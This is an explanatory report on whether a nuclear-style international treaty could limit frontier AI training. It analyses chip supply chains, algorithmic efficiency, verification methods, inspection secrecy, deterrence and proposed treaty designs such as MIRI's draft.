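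Older treaty systems can outlast the conditions that produced them. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, even as relations between the major powers deteriorated. But those safeguards depend on agreements that governments negotiated decades ago. A treaty on a new technology would need new consent, which governments have rarely given since the 1990s.

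## How far does AI resemble nuclear weapons as something to control?

Nuclear safeguards work because inspectors can find plutonium, weigh it and say how much would be dangerous. They can't do any of this with a trained AI model, which is a computer file, but they can do some of it with the chips used to train it. The case for a nuclear-style treaty therefore depends mainly on controlling chips.

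Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of their authors justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also finds the resemblance in "consequences rather than physics". But a treaty needs something that inspectors can check, so the physical differences matter as well:

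| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Supply chain | Many countries have uranium, but few can enrich it | A few factories make nearly all advanced chips |
| Facilities | Reactors are conspicuous, but states have hidden enrichment plants | Large data centres are conspicuous, but small groups of chips are not |
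| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone who has the file can copy a model |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | Uses in most industries |
| Owner | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Tests, experiments and limited incidents |
| Effect on attackers | Possession deters them | Unclear |

### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

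The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for training AI models. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A few factories make virtually all the most advanced chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the circuits.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has proposed an international halt to advanced AI development. But opponents of a treaty, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe the same bottlenecks.

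In this respect chips may be easier to control than uranium, which comes from mines in many countries. Inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factories. Most of the chips also go to two countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year uses little power and can fit inside a warehouse.

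Hatz notes that individual chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive. They are also easy to smuggle. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Running them all at one site would take well over 100 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal. Researchers are getting better at spreading the work across many small sites, which would be less conspicuous.

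A treaty based on chips would have to account for those already sold as well as new ones. The task is growing quickly because the computing power that companies add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### How long would a limit on training last?

The IAEA can keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. Chips have no fixed equivalent because, as developers improve their methods and data, they need less training compute to reach the same capability.

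Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and a treaty bans any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Training the capability would take 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 about nine and a half months at 40% of their top speed. In the same time, a company with 100 of these chips, which cost it a few million dollars, could perform only 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of f each year, the number of years until a smaller amount c is enough is

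t = log(10²⁷ ÷ c) ÷ log f

One possible value of f comes from prices. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

With f at 13, the treaty's limit could fail even if nobody broke it. A developer could reach the dangerous capability within the limit after 11 months, and the company with 100 chips could reach it after 2.7 years.

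This calculation may wrongly assume that falling prices reflect falling training needs. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, not of training them. Prices can fall because companies compete harder, accept losses or buy better chips, and none of these reduces the number of operations training takes. A developer can even cut running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which uses more training compute.

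The price trend is also uncertain. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted for quality differently and found that prices fell by only about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more text to reason before answering.

Direct estimates of training needs vary just as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the gain from better algorithms alone at about threefold, in a passage quoted by *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The highest estimate, sixtyfold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. These rates give very different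 lifetimes for the same limit:

| Yearly fall in training needs | Source of the rate | Time until a run within the limit is enough | Time until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress*, algorithms alone | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 3 years |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye's price trend | 11 months | 2.7 years |
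| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months | 1.7 years |

A limit on the size of training runs might remain effective for longer than past trends suggest, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. In Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a company with 100 chips would gain less from such improvements than the leading laboratories. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the measured progress in efficiency. The evidence is thin because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to runs 100,000 times as large.

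Small developers can also use distillation, in which they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and used only 3% of the compute. But distillation requires a stronger model, so it would not be available if a treaty prevented anyone from training one.

Governments could keep lowering the limit as methods improved. If the methods became 13 times as efficient each year, governments would have to reduce the limit from 10²⁶ to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP within two years to keep the same safety margin. A hundred chips could perform that many operations in under six months, so inspectors would have to watch thousands of small companies and universities.

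Barnett would also restrict research into more efficient training. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and the nuclear precedent offers little support for it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explicitly protects its members' right to do peaceful nuclear research.

### Copying a trained model

Someone who steals the design of a nuclear bomb still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who steals a frontier model has almost everything needed to use it. Barnett says the leading open-weight models are about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that a few chips are enough to run a frontier model.

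Often nobody needs to steal a model, because developers publish the weights of models nearly as capable as the best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these open-weight models lag behind closed ones by looking up when a closed model had first matched each one. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In hacking skill, open-weight models were six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

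These figures compare models the public can use. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so governments with access to unreleased models could have more warning.

An open-weight model can already do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, the leading open-weight model for hacking, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the weaknesses from fixes that had not yet reached users. Hardware is not much of an obstacle either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card in 2025 were a year or less behind frontier models.

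Because AI models can be copied, a treaty could not repeat one of the main achievements of nuclear arms control, the verified destruction of weapons. The superpowers destroyed missiles while the other side's inspectors watched, but no inspector can confirm that a company or government has deleted every copy of a model. Developers save many copies on many different chips during training, and could easily keep another elsewhere. A treaty could stop developers from building new dangerous models, but it could not reliably eliminate those that already exist.

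If recent delays continue, governments would have roughly three to seven months between the public release of a dangerous capability and its appearance in a file anyone can download. That might be long enough to forbid the open release, but it is far too short to negotiate a treaty.

### Can states count and cap AI?

Afina and Lewis object to the nuclear model because bomb-making leaves measurable traces, whereas AI is software with uses throughout society. They argue that this makes AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons".

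Dodge and Hochberg make a similar argument from a more hawkish position. They say that arms control relies on a "count-and-cap" approach, which can't work for a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email campaign at noon, and inspectors would see no change in what its owner possessed. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, wrote most of the part of their article that contains this argument.)

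They are right that counting models would achieve little, but their own recommendation weakens their case against counting chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the machines to make them, and they think this advantage could last up to ten years. Governments would also need to know where the chips are to enforce such a ban. The important difference between an export ban and a treaty is political. A ban doesn't need China's consent and can still be useful if some chips get through, while a treaty partner would tolerate much less evasion.

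Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved a dispute about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, writes Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Iran's enrichment programme is a good example, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Critics of the comparison with AI often assume that this line is clear. States settled on lines through long negotiations, and adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones.

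This history shows that a treaty can work without a natural dividing line, but the nuclear negotiators at least had something to measure. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, and instruments can measure the difference. Chips have no comparable grades, since the same ones can train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

There is also no agreed test for a dangerous model. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no method that would settle a dispute as conclusively.

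Negotiators would probably have to use training compute instead. A treaty can specify it as a number, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. They would also have to allow most uses of chips. Countries can generate electricity without nuclear power, but few would agree to give up AI in medicine, science and business. Barnett's plan tries to limit this loss by letting people keep using existing models.

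### Ownership, warning and deterrence

Governments developed nuclear weapons and keep them "strictly under lock and key" (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*). Private companies lead AI development, and their interest in profit may conflict with safety. This makes a treaty more complicated but not impossible, because governments can pass laws that bind companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows international inspectors into private chemical plants.

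AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, said there might be more political will once AI systems clearly threatened civilisation. If major treaties usually follow catastrophes, she asked, "Can we not skip that step?" Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they could not stop the spread. An AI catastrophe might start negotiations, as the bomb did in 1946, but would not guarantee a treaty.

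Deterrence may be a more serious difference. A state with nuclear weapons can discourage an attack because it could destroy the attacker's cities in response. Fujimoto and Benz describe how American superiority gave way to a balance in which neither superpower could win a nuclear war. Both then had reason to limit weapons that made the balance less stable.

A frontier model doesn't protect its owner as nuclear weapons do. It could help a state attack computer networks or design weapons, but rivals can't easily judge how much damage it could do in retaliation. Some strategists have therefore proposed a different form of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hatz describes. States would discourage one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the data centres involved. The threat works only while such projects need large, vulnerable sites. If the compute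 needed for training keeps falling, both this deterrence and a limit on training compute could fail.

Without a stable balance, states would also be more tempted to cheat. New START left each side so many warheads that a few hidden ones would hardly have mattered, but one secret training run might matter a great deal if it gave a state a decisive lead. An AI treaty might therefore need stricter checks than the nuclear treaties did, even though AI is harder to inspect.

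The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that major powers had never agreed to limit the development of a technology that they considered vital to their security and could not replace. The 1972 limits on missile defences come close to an exception, but both superpowers could still rely on their nuclear missiles.

### Which differences would defeat a treaty?

A treaty to eliminate an AI capability that had already spread would fail, because people could keep copying the models. A treaty that simply banned "dangerous models" would also fail, because its members could not agree on which models it covered. A treaty limiting new training could still work, as long as training requires large numbers of chips and inspectors can find most of them.

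Because AI has private owners and civilian uses, that treaty would require governments to regulate companies and inspectors to check what chips were being used for. The falling number of chips needed for training is a greater threat to the treaty. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but if a few dozen chips eventually became enough, no practical system of inspection could enforce the limit.

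Barnett sorts the possible obstacles by how hard they would be to reverse. A state that refuses inspections can change its mind, and governments can curb the political influence of AI companies. Chips would be difficult to find once they had spread around the world. It would be almost impossible to make researchers forget a more efficient training method or to recover a dangerous model after its release. On this view, if governments wait for better relations with their rivals, there could be nothing left to control by the time an agreement is politically possible.

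Barnett accepts that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first that people could not contain. That uncertainty is a better reason to start recording where chips go, which costs relatively little, than to halt AI development at once.

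## How could compliance with an AI treaty be checked?

To check compliance with a treaty that limited AI training, each government would need to know where the others' AI chips are, what the chips are doing, and whether researchers are continuing banned work elsewhere. Satellites and inspectors can already find most of the largest data centres. Small hidden sites are much harder to find, and the lower the treaty's limit on training, the more they matter.

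### What inspectors would have to catch

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains numbers that make the task concrete:

- No new training run may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and inspectors may supervise them.
- Models that already exist may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
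- Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed that threshold by accident. The 10²⁴ limit is stricter, as it was slightly below what developers were using for models near the frontier in August 2025.

An H100 performs nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and developers do well to use half of that capacity during training. The number of seconds that N chips need for a training run is therefore

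t = FLOP ÷ (N × 5 × 10¹⁴)

For 16 chips and 10²² FLOP, this gives 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. The last column of the table shows when the draft's implementation plan expects authorities to be monitoring all clusters above each size:

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Day 100 |
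| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 3.3 weeks | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |

Someone with 16 chips could easily reach the level that requires supervision, but would need four years to reach the level that is banned. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the banned level in just over three weeks. Those 1,000 chips would cost about $30 million, which most governments and many companies could afford.

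The draft's deadlines, like the IAEA's, are shorter where a country could violate the treaty more quickly. But they are inconsistent, because the treaty text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, while the implementation plan allows two years for the smallest of these clusters.

Using lower-precision numbers could shorten these times. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer can't use lower precision to fit a larger run under the limit. But a hidden cluster using 8-bit numbers would reach the limit in half the time, about 12 days for 1,000 chips and two years for 16. Newer chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which could halve the time again if developers can train good models with them.

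Someone trying to evade the treaty could also start from an existing open-weight model. The limit on further training is a tenth of the limit on training a new model, so 1,000 chips could exceed it in little more than two days and 16 chips in about five months.

Better algorithms would weaken the 16-chip rule even if everyone obeyed it. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years of such progress, a model that would take 16 chips four years to train today would take them about five months. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take them two weeks.

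Finally, someone could pool many small sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips have as much computing power as the 1,000-chip cluster, although slow connections between them would lengthen the run. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection. Barnett suggests that governments could tighten limits on memory, which restrict the size of the model each site can hold, or lower the number of unmonitored chips allowed. Lowering that number would mean inspecting many more people.

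### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory judge this technically sufficient today, because governments could stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. China's growing chip industry will make tracking harder, since inspectors would need access to its factories too.

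Factory tracking does not cover the chips that companies have already sold. Governments would begin by declaring those chips. MIRI's draft requires each country to list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the limit, and to update the list at least every 90 days. Declarations need new laws but no new technology. But a government planning to cheat would leave its secret chips off the list.

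Inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a thousand hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each. Knowing who owns the chips also isn't enough to locate them. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of them to specific buildings, although it looked just for large sites.

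Satellites can search a country for data centres without its permission. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. Smaller sites are harder to identify. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In a small test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

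These results assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could be deliberately concealed, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find well-guarded underwater data centres. However, intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than public research suggests.

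Electricity records are also available now, if the power companies cooperate. Data centres use a lot of power steadily, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that it hadn't been converted into a data centre. A government could also keep its use out of these records by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

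### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, limited mainly by the labour it requires. Random checks would reduce the work. If a data centre declared 100,000 chips but its owner had secretly moved 1,000 and left dummies in their place, inspectors who tested about 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Cameras and seals could monitor the chips between visits, as they do at nuclear plants.

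Inspectors would need more than a chip count to find out what the chips are computing. They could attach devices that measure power use and network traffic. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so inspectors could also require slow cables between chips to hinder training. This would become less reliable if researchers found ways to train with less communication.

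*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit where a cluster connects to the outside world and record fingerprints of the data going in and out. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the data. It doesn't reveal the data, but if the owner later hands over a file, inspectors can use the fingerprint to check that the file is the original. The device is still at the research stage, and it would cover only clusters that inspectors already know about.

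Manufacturers could also build controls into chips to report their location or block unlicensed work. The draft cites a 2024 estimate that controls strong enough to use against a state trying to cheat undetected would take two to five years to develop. MIRI's researchers wrote in 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since then. Software updates could add location reporting to existing chips sooner, but owners could decline to install the updates, and a capable government could probably defeat the reporting.

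*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends practising verification on export controls, where the United States already needs to know what happens to chips it has sold. A method that failed there would do less damage than under a treaty. The paper describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, while audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer would be new.

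Training records could provide the most direct evidence. The developer would declare what each chip was doing and save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would pick parts of the record at random, rerun them and compare the results. If 1% of the record were false, they would have to rerun about 300 parts for a 95% chance of picking a false one. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that 1% could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks. The method requires access to the developer's code and data and a computer that both sides trust, and it misses anything done on undeclared chips.

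None of the methods for checking chip use is ready for a treaty between rivals. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. MIRI's draft also falls back on shutdowns. If inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors then confirm that they stay off. This is easy to check, but it conflicts with the draft's promise that people could keep using existing models. Better verification devices would therefore reduce the need for shutdowns as well as make a treaty safer.

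### Looking for banned research

MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. This research leaves less physical evidence than a data centre because it can be done on ordinary computers, and small experiments would be legal under the 16-chip rule. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on information from people.

The draft proposes interviews with AI researchers, checks on where they work, protection for whistleblowers, and auditors inside organisations whose work is close to the banned topics. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could start using human sources of this kind in less than a year.

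Interviews and whistleblowing depend on people being willing to talk, which is their main weakness. The draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the interviews, to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. A researcher who knows of a violation is unlikely to reveal it in front of that government. Whistleblowers would also be in much greater danger in China than in the United States, so the two countries' violations would not be equally likely to be detected.

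AI makes compliance harder to check because fewer people need to know about a violation. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought existing models were probably not capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's prospectus said that its models were increasingly doing the company's research. Inspectors would now have to check how people use existing models, as well as whether they are training new ones. The draft acknowledges that use is much harder to verify than training.

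### How the task compares with the IAEA's

For chips, a rough equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity is the number needed to break the 10²⁴ limit before inspectors discover the cluster. That number is about 260 chips if discovery takes 90 days, and about 770 if it takes 30. A 770-chip cluster is less than a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect and contains about one in 26,000 of the world's frontier AI chips.

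At declared sites, checking AI chips is similar to checking nuclear material, and may even be easier because inspectors can count chips exactly. Plutonium in a processing plant sticks to pipes and is lost in waste, so the measured amount never exactly matches the records. AI looks harder to check at undeclared sites. Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces, but chips leave no such trace once they are removed. The number of chips needed would also fall below 260 as algorithms improved.

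In an early comparison with nuclear arms control, Baker (2023) was fairly hopeful about verifying an AI treaty. The strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, limits on superpower arsenals and test bans had no known major failures. The failures, such as the one in Iraq, happened under weaker systems. For the likely objections to inspecting AI chips, Baker looked for nuclear cases where states had accepted something similar or worse. On secrecy, for example, the two superpowers had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Rough calculations also suggested that inspecting data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards.

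That conclusion depended on governments first developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and then building a limited system that they could expand quickly when they had the political will. Three years later, neither the methods nor the system exists. The nuclear record is also less reassuring than it sounds, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the strongest systems, and nobody knows how many violations went undetected.

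Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. The agency looks for contradictions among what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news reports. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each tool, covering both the development of models and the computing power behind them, then judged each equivalent on how complex it was, whether it needed cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could start within a year.

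Many of the 24 tools depend on measuring nuclear material. Krawec discusses three that don't have to:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, research papers, patents and chip shipments, tagged by country and company | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports | Extra information from developers about incidents, tests and audits | Medium, because companies have to agree |
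| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low, because no international body can demand it |

Krawec's ratings measure how soon somebody could introduce a tool, not how much cheating it would expose. The database is one of the easiest tools to transfer and a sensible first step, but public information has located only a small share of the world's chips. A treaty like MIRI's could not work without an inventory, which received the lowest rating. Like the other essential tools, the inventory has to wait for an agreement.

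### Proof without giving away secrets

Inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn things it has good reason to hide. Daley's examples for a large data centre include how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. A rival could work out the pace of a company's experiments by combining even summary reports with satellite images and job advertisements. It could also store the data and analyse them later with better AI.

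MIRI's draft treaty would require developers to show inspectors all their training code and data before any run above 10²² FLOP. To limit leaks, it would keep a log of what inspectors see and forbid them to take away storage devices. It would also allow sensitive sites to have fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. But governments would most want to protect their military data centres, which are also likely places for a secret project, so lighter inspection there would weaken the treaty where it is needed most.

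Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology may not help, because a tool that is better at detecting violations is usually also better for spying.

To slow this cycle, Daley recommends that the inspected country be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Rival governments could also test equipment together before they negotiate, to find out what it detects and what sensitive information it reveals. Scientists spent two decades on similar joint work for the nuclear test ban, which is far too long for AI. Some Chinese and Western researchers have begun to cooperate outside government. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier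 AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), groups the options into human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure. It concludes that some methods are more mature than others and that authorities and companies in both countries need to help test them.

### Who would inspect?

The choice of inspectors affects how much secret information a government has to reveal, and to whom. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compared 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties. In agreements between two countries, the countries inspected each other 95% of the time. In agreements among more than two, international organisations provided the inspectors 47% of the time. These organisations also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

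Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation for AI that would rely mainly on continuous data about electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the data could automatically trigger a short-notice inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The need for an accusation is a real problem under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose short-notice inspections have gone unused. Staffing might be harder to solve, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

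MIRI's draft combines both models. A technical body coordinates the work, while the United States and China each carry out their own checks. That may be wise, because neither country is likely to rely on someone else's inspectors for its security.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score reflects the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, the inspectors' independence, whether inspections start automatically, the use of satellites and similar means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.8, and the Biological Weapons Convention only 18.8.

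Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the biological treaty shows that danger alone does not produce strong checks. Wan and colleagues think politics better explains such exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the incentive and the power to demand thorough inspections of the other, while treaties with many members tended to have weaker checks for equally dangerous weapons. For AI, the researchers expect reporting duties and agreed triggers to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data.

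The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, and they measure what a treaty provides for rather than what happens in practice. New START, for example, has the second-highest score even though its inspections collapsed.

### How much verification is enough?

No verification system could prove that no secret computing cluster exists. Governments have accepted this kind of doubt before. When the US Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, the American negotiator Paul Nitze argued that verification was good enough if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. Daley proposes much the same test for AI and adds that the monitoring must be safe enough for the inspected country to accept. Inspectors who discovered a banned training run only after the model was finished and copied would be too late to give warning.

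To apply this test, negotiators would have to agree on how large a violation inspectors must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Suppose a secret 1,000-chip project takes a year to build, staff and run, and all the methods together have a 10% chance of exposing it in any month. The chance of exposure within the year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. The long preparation helps inspectors, because the training alone would take only about three weeks.

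Whether 72% is enough depends on what a cheat stands to win and lose. If p is the chance of exposure in time, L the loss from being caught and G the gain from succeeding, cheating doesn't pay when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

A 72% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating as long as the gain from cheating is less than about two and a half times the loss from being caught. A government that believed superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals might think the gain was ten times the loss. Inspectors would then need a 91% chance of catching it. Verification that is adequate while governments see AI as one advantage among many could therefore become inadequate once they see it as decisive.

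A high chance of detection also requires accepting false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres large enough to house 100 H100s. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 of them with a method that flags 90% of violators and 1% of innocent sites. If there is one violator, they will have to visit about 100 innocent sites to have a 90% chance of finding it. That is far more than the handful of inspections a year that the superpowers argued over in 1963.

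A higher limit on training would make verification much easier. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With the same assumptions about chip speed as before, a cheat would need this many hidden chips to reach each limit within 90 days:

| Limit on a training run | Hidden chips needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 260 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,600 |
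| 10²⁶ FLOP | 26,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 260,000 |

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips if nobody has disguised it. A site just too small for satellites to find would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which would leave time to find it through informants and sales records. Existing methods could therefore give reasonable, though not complete, assurance about a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Checking a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require finding clusters that look like ordinary buildings from above.

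The higher limit would allow training runs 100 times as large as MIRI considers safe. If MIRI is right about the danger, the limit that inspectors can check today is too high to prevent it. Missed violations would matter less under a treaty that only required governments to declare their largest training runs than under a ban, because a single undeclared run would not defeat the treaty's whole purpose.

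## Which AI treaties have been proposed, and what would trigger them?

The main proposals for AI treaties differ on whether and when companies should stop training more capable models. Some would halt this training immediately and let it resume once somebody has shown that it is safe. Others would let it continue until officials judge that a disaster is close. Still others would ban no training and rely on inspections or trade pressure.

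### Five designs

| Design | What it forbids | When the duty begins | Who must join | Who decides | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft (2025) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | At once | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | A council led by those two countries | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024) | Potentially unsafe training | When loss of control is too close | At least the United States and China | National AI safety institutes | Not specified |
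| Miotti and Wasil's plan (2023) | Training above a compute cap, except in one international laboratory | At once | All major governments | The laboratory and its member governments | Emergency shutdown |
| Certification of countries (2023) | Some trade with countries whose AI rules are inadequate | When a country fails certification | Enough large economies to make exclusion costly | An international certifying body | Loss of trade |
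| Inspectorate like the IAEA (2023) | Nothing by itself | When a project passes a threshold of capability or resources | Not specified | The inspectorate | Not specified |

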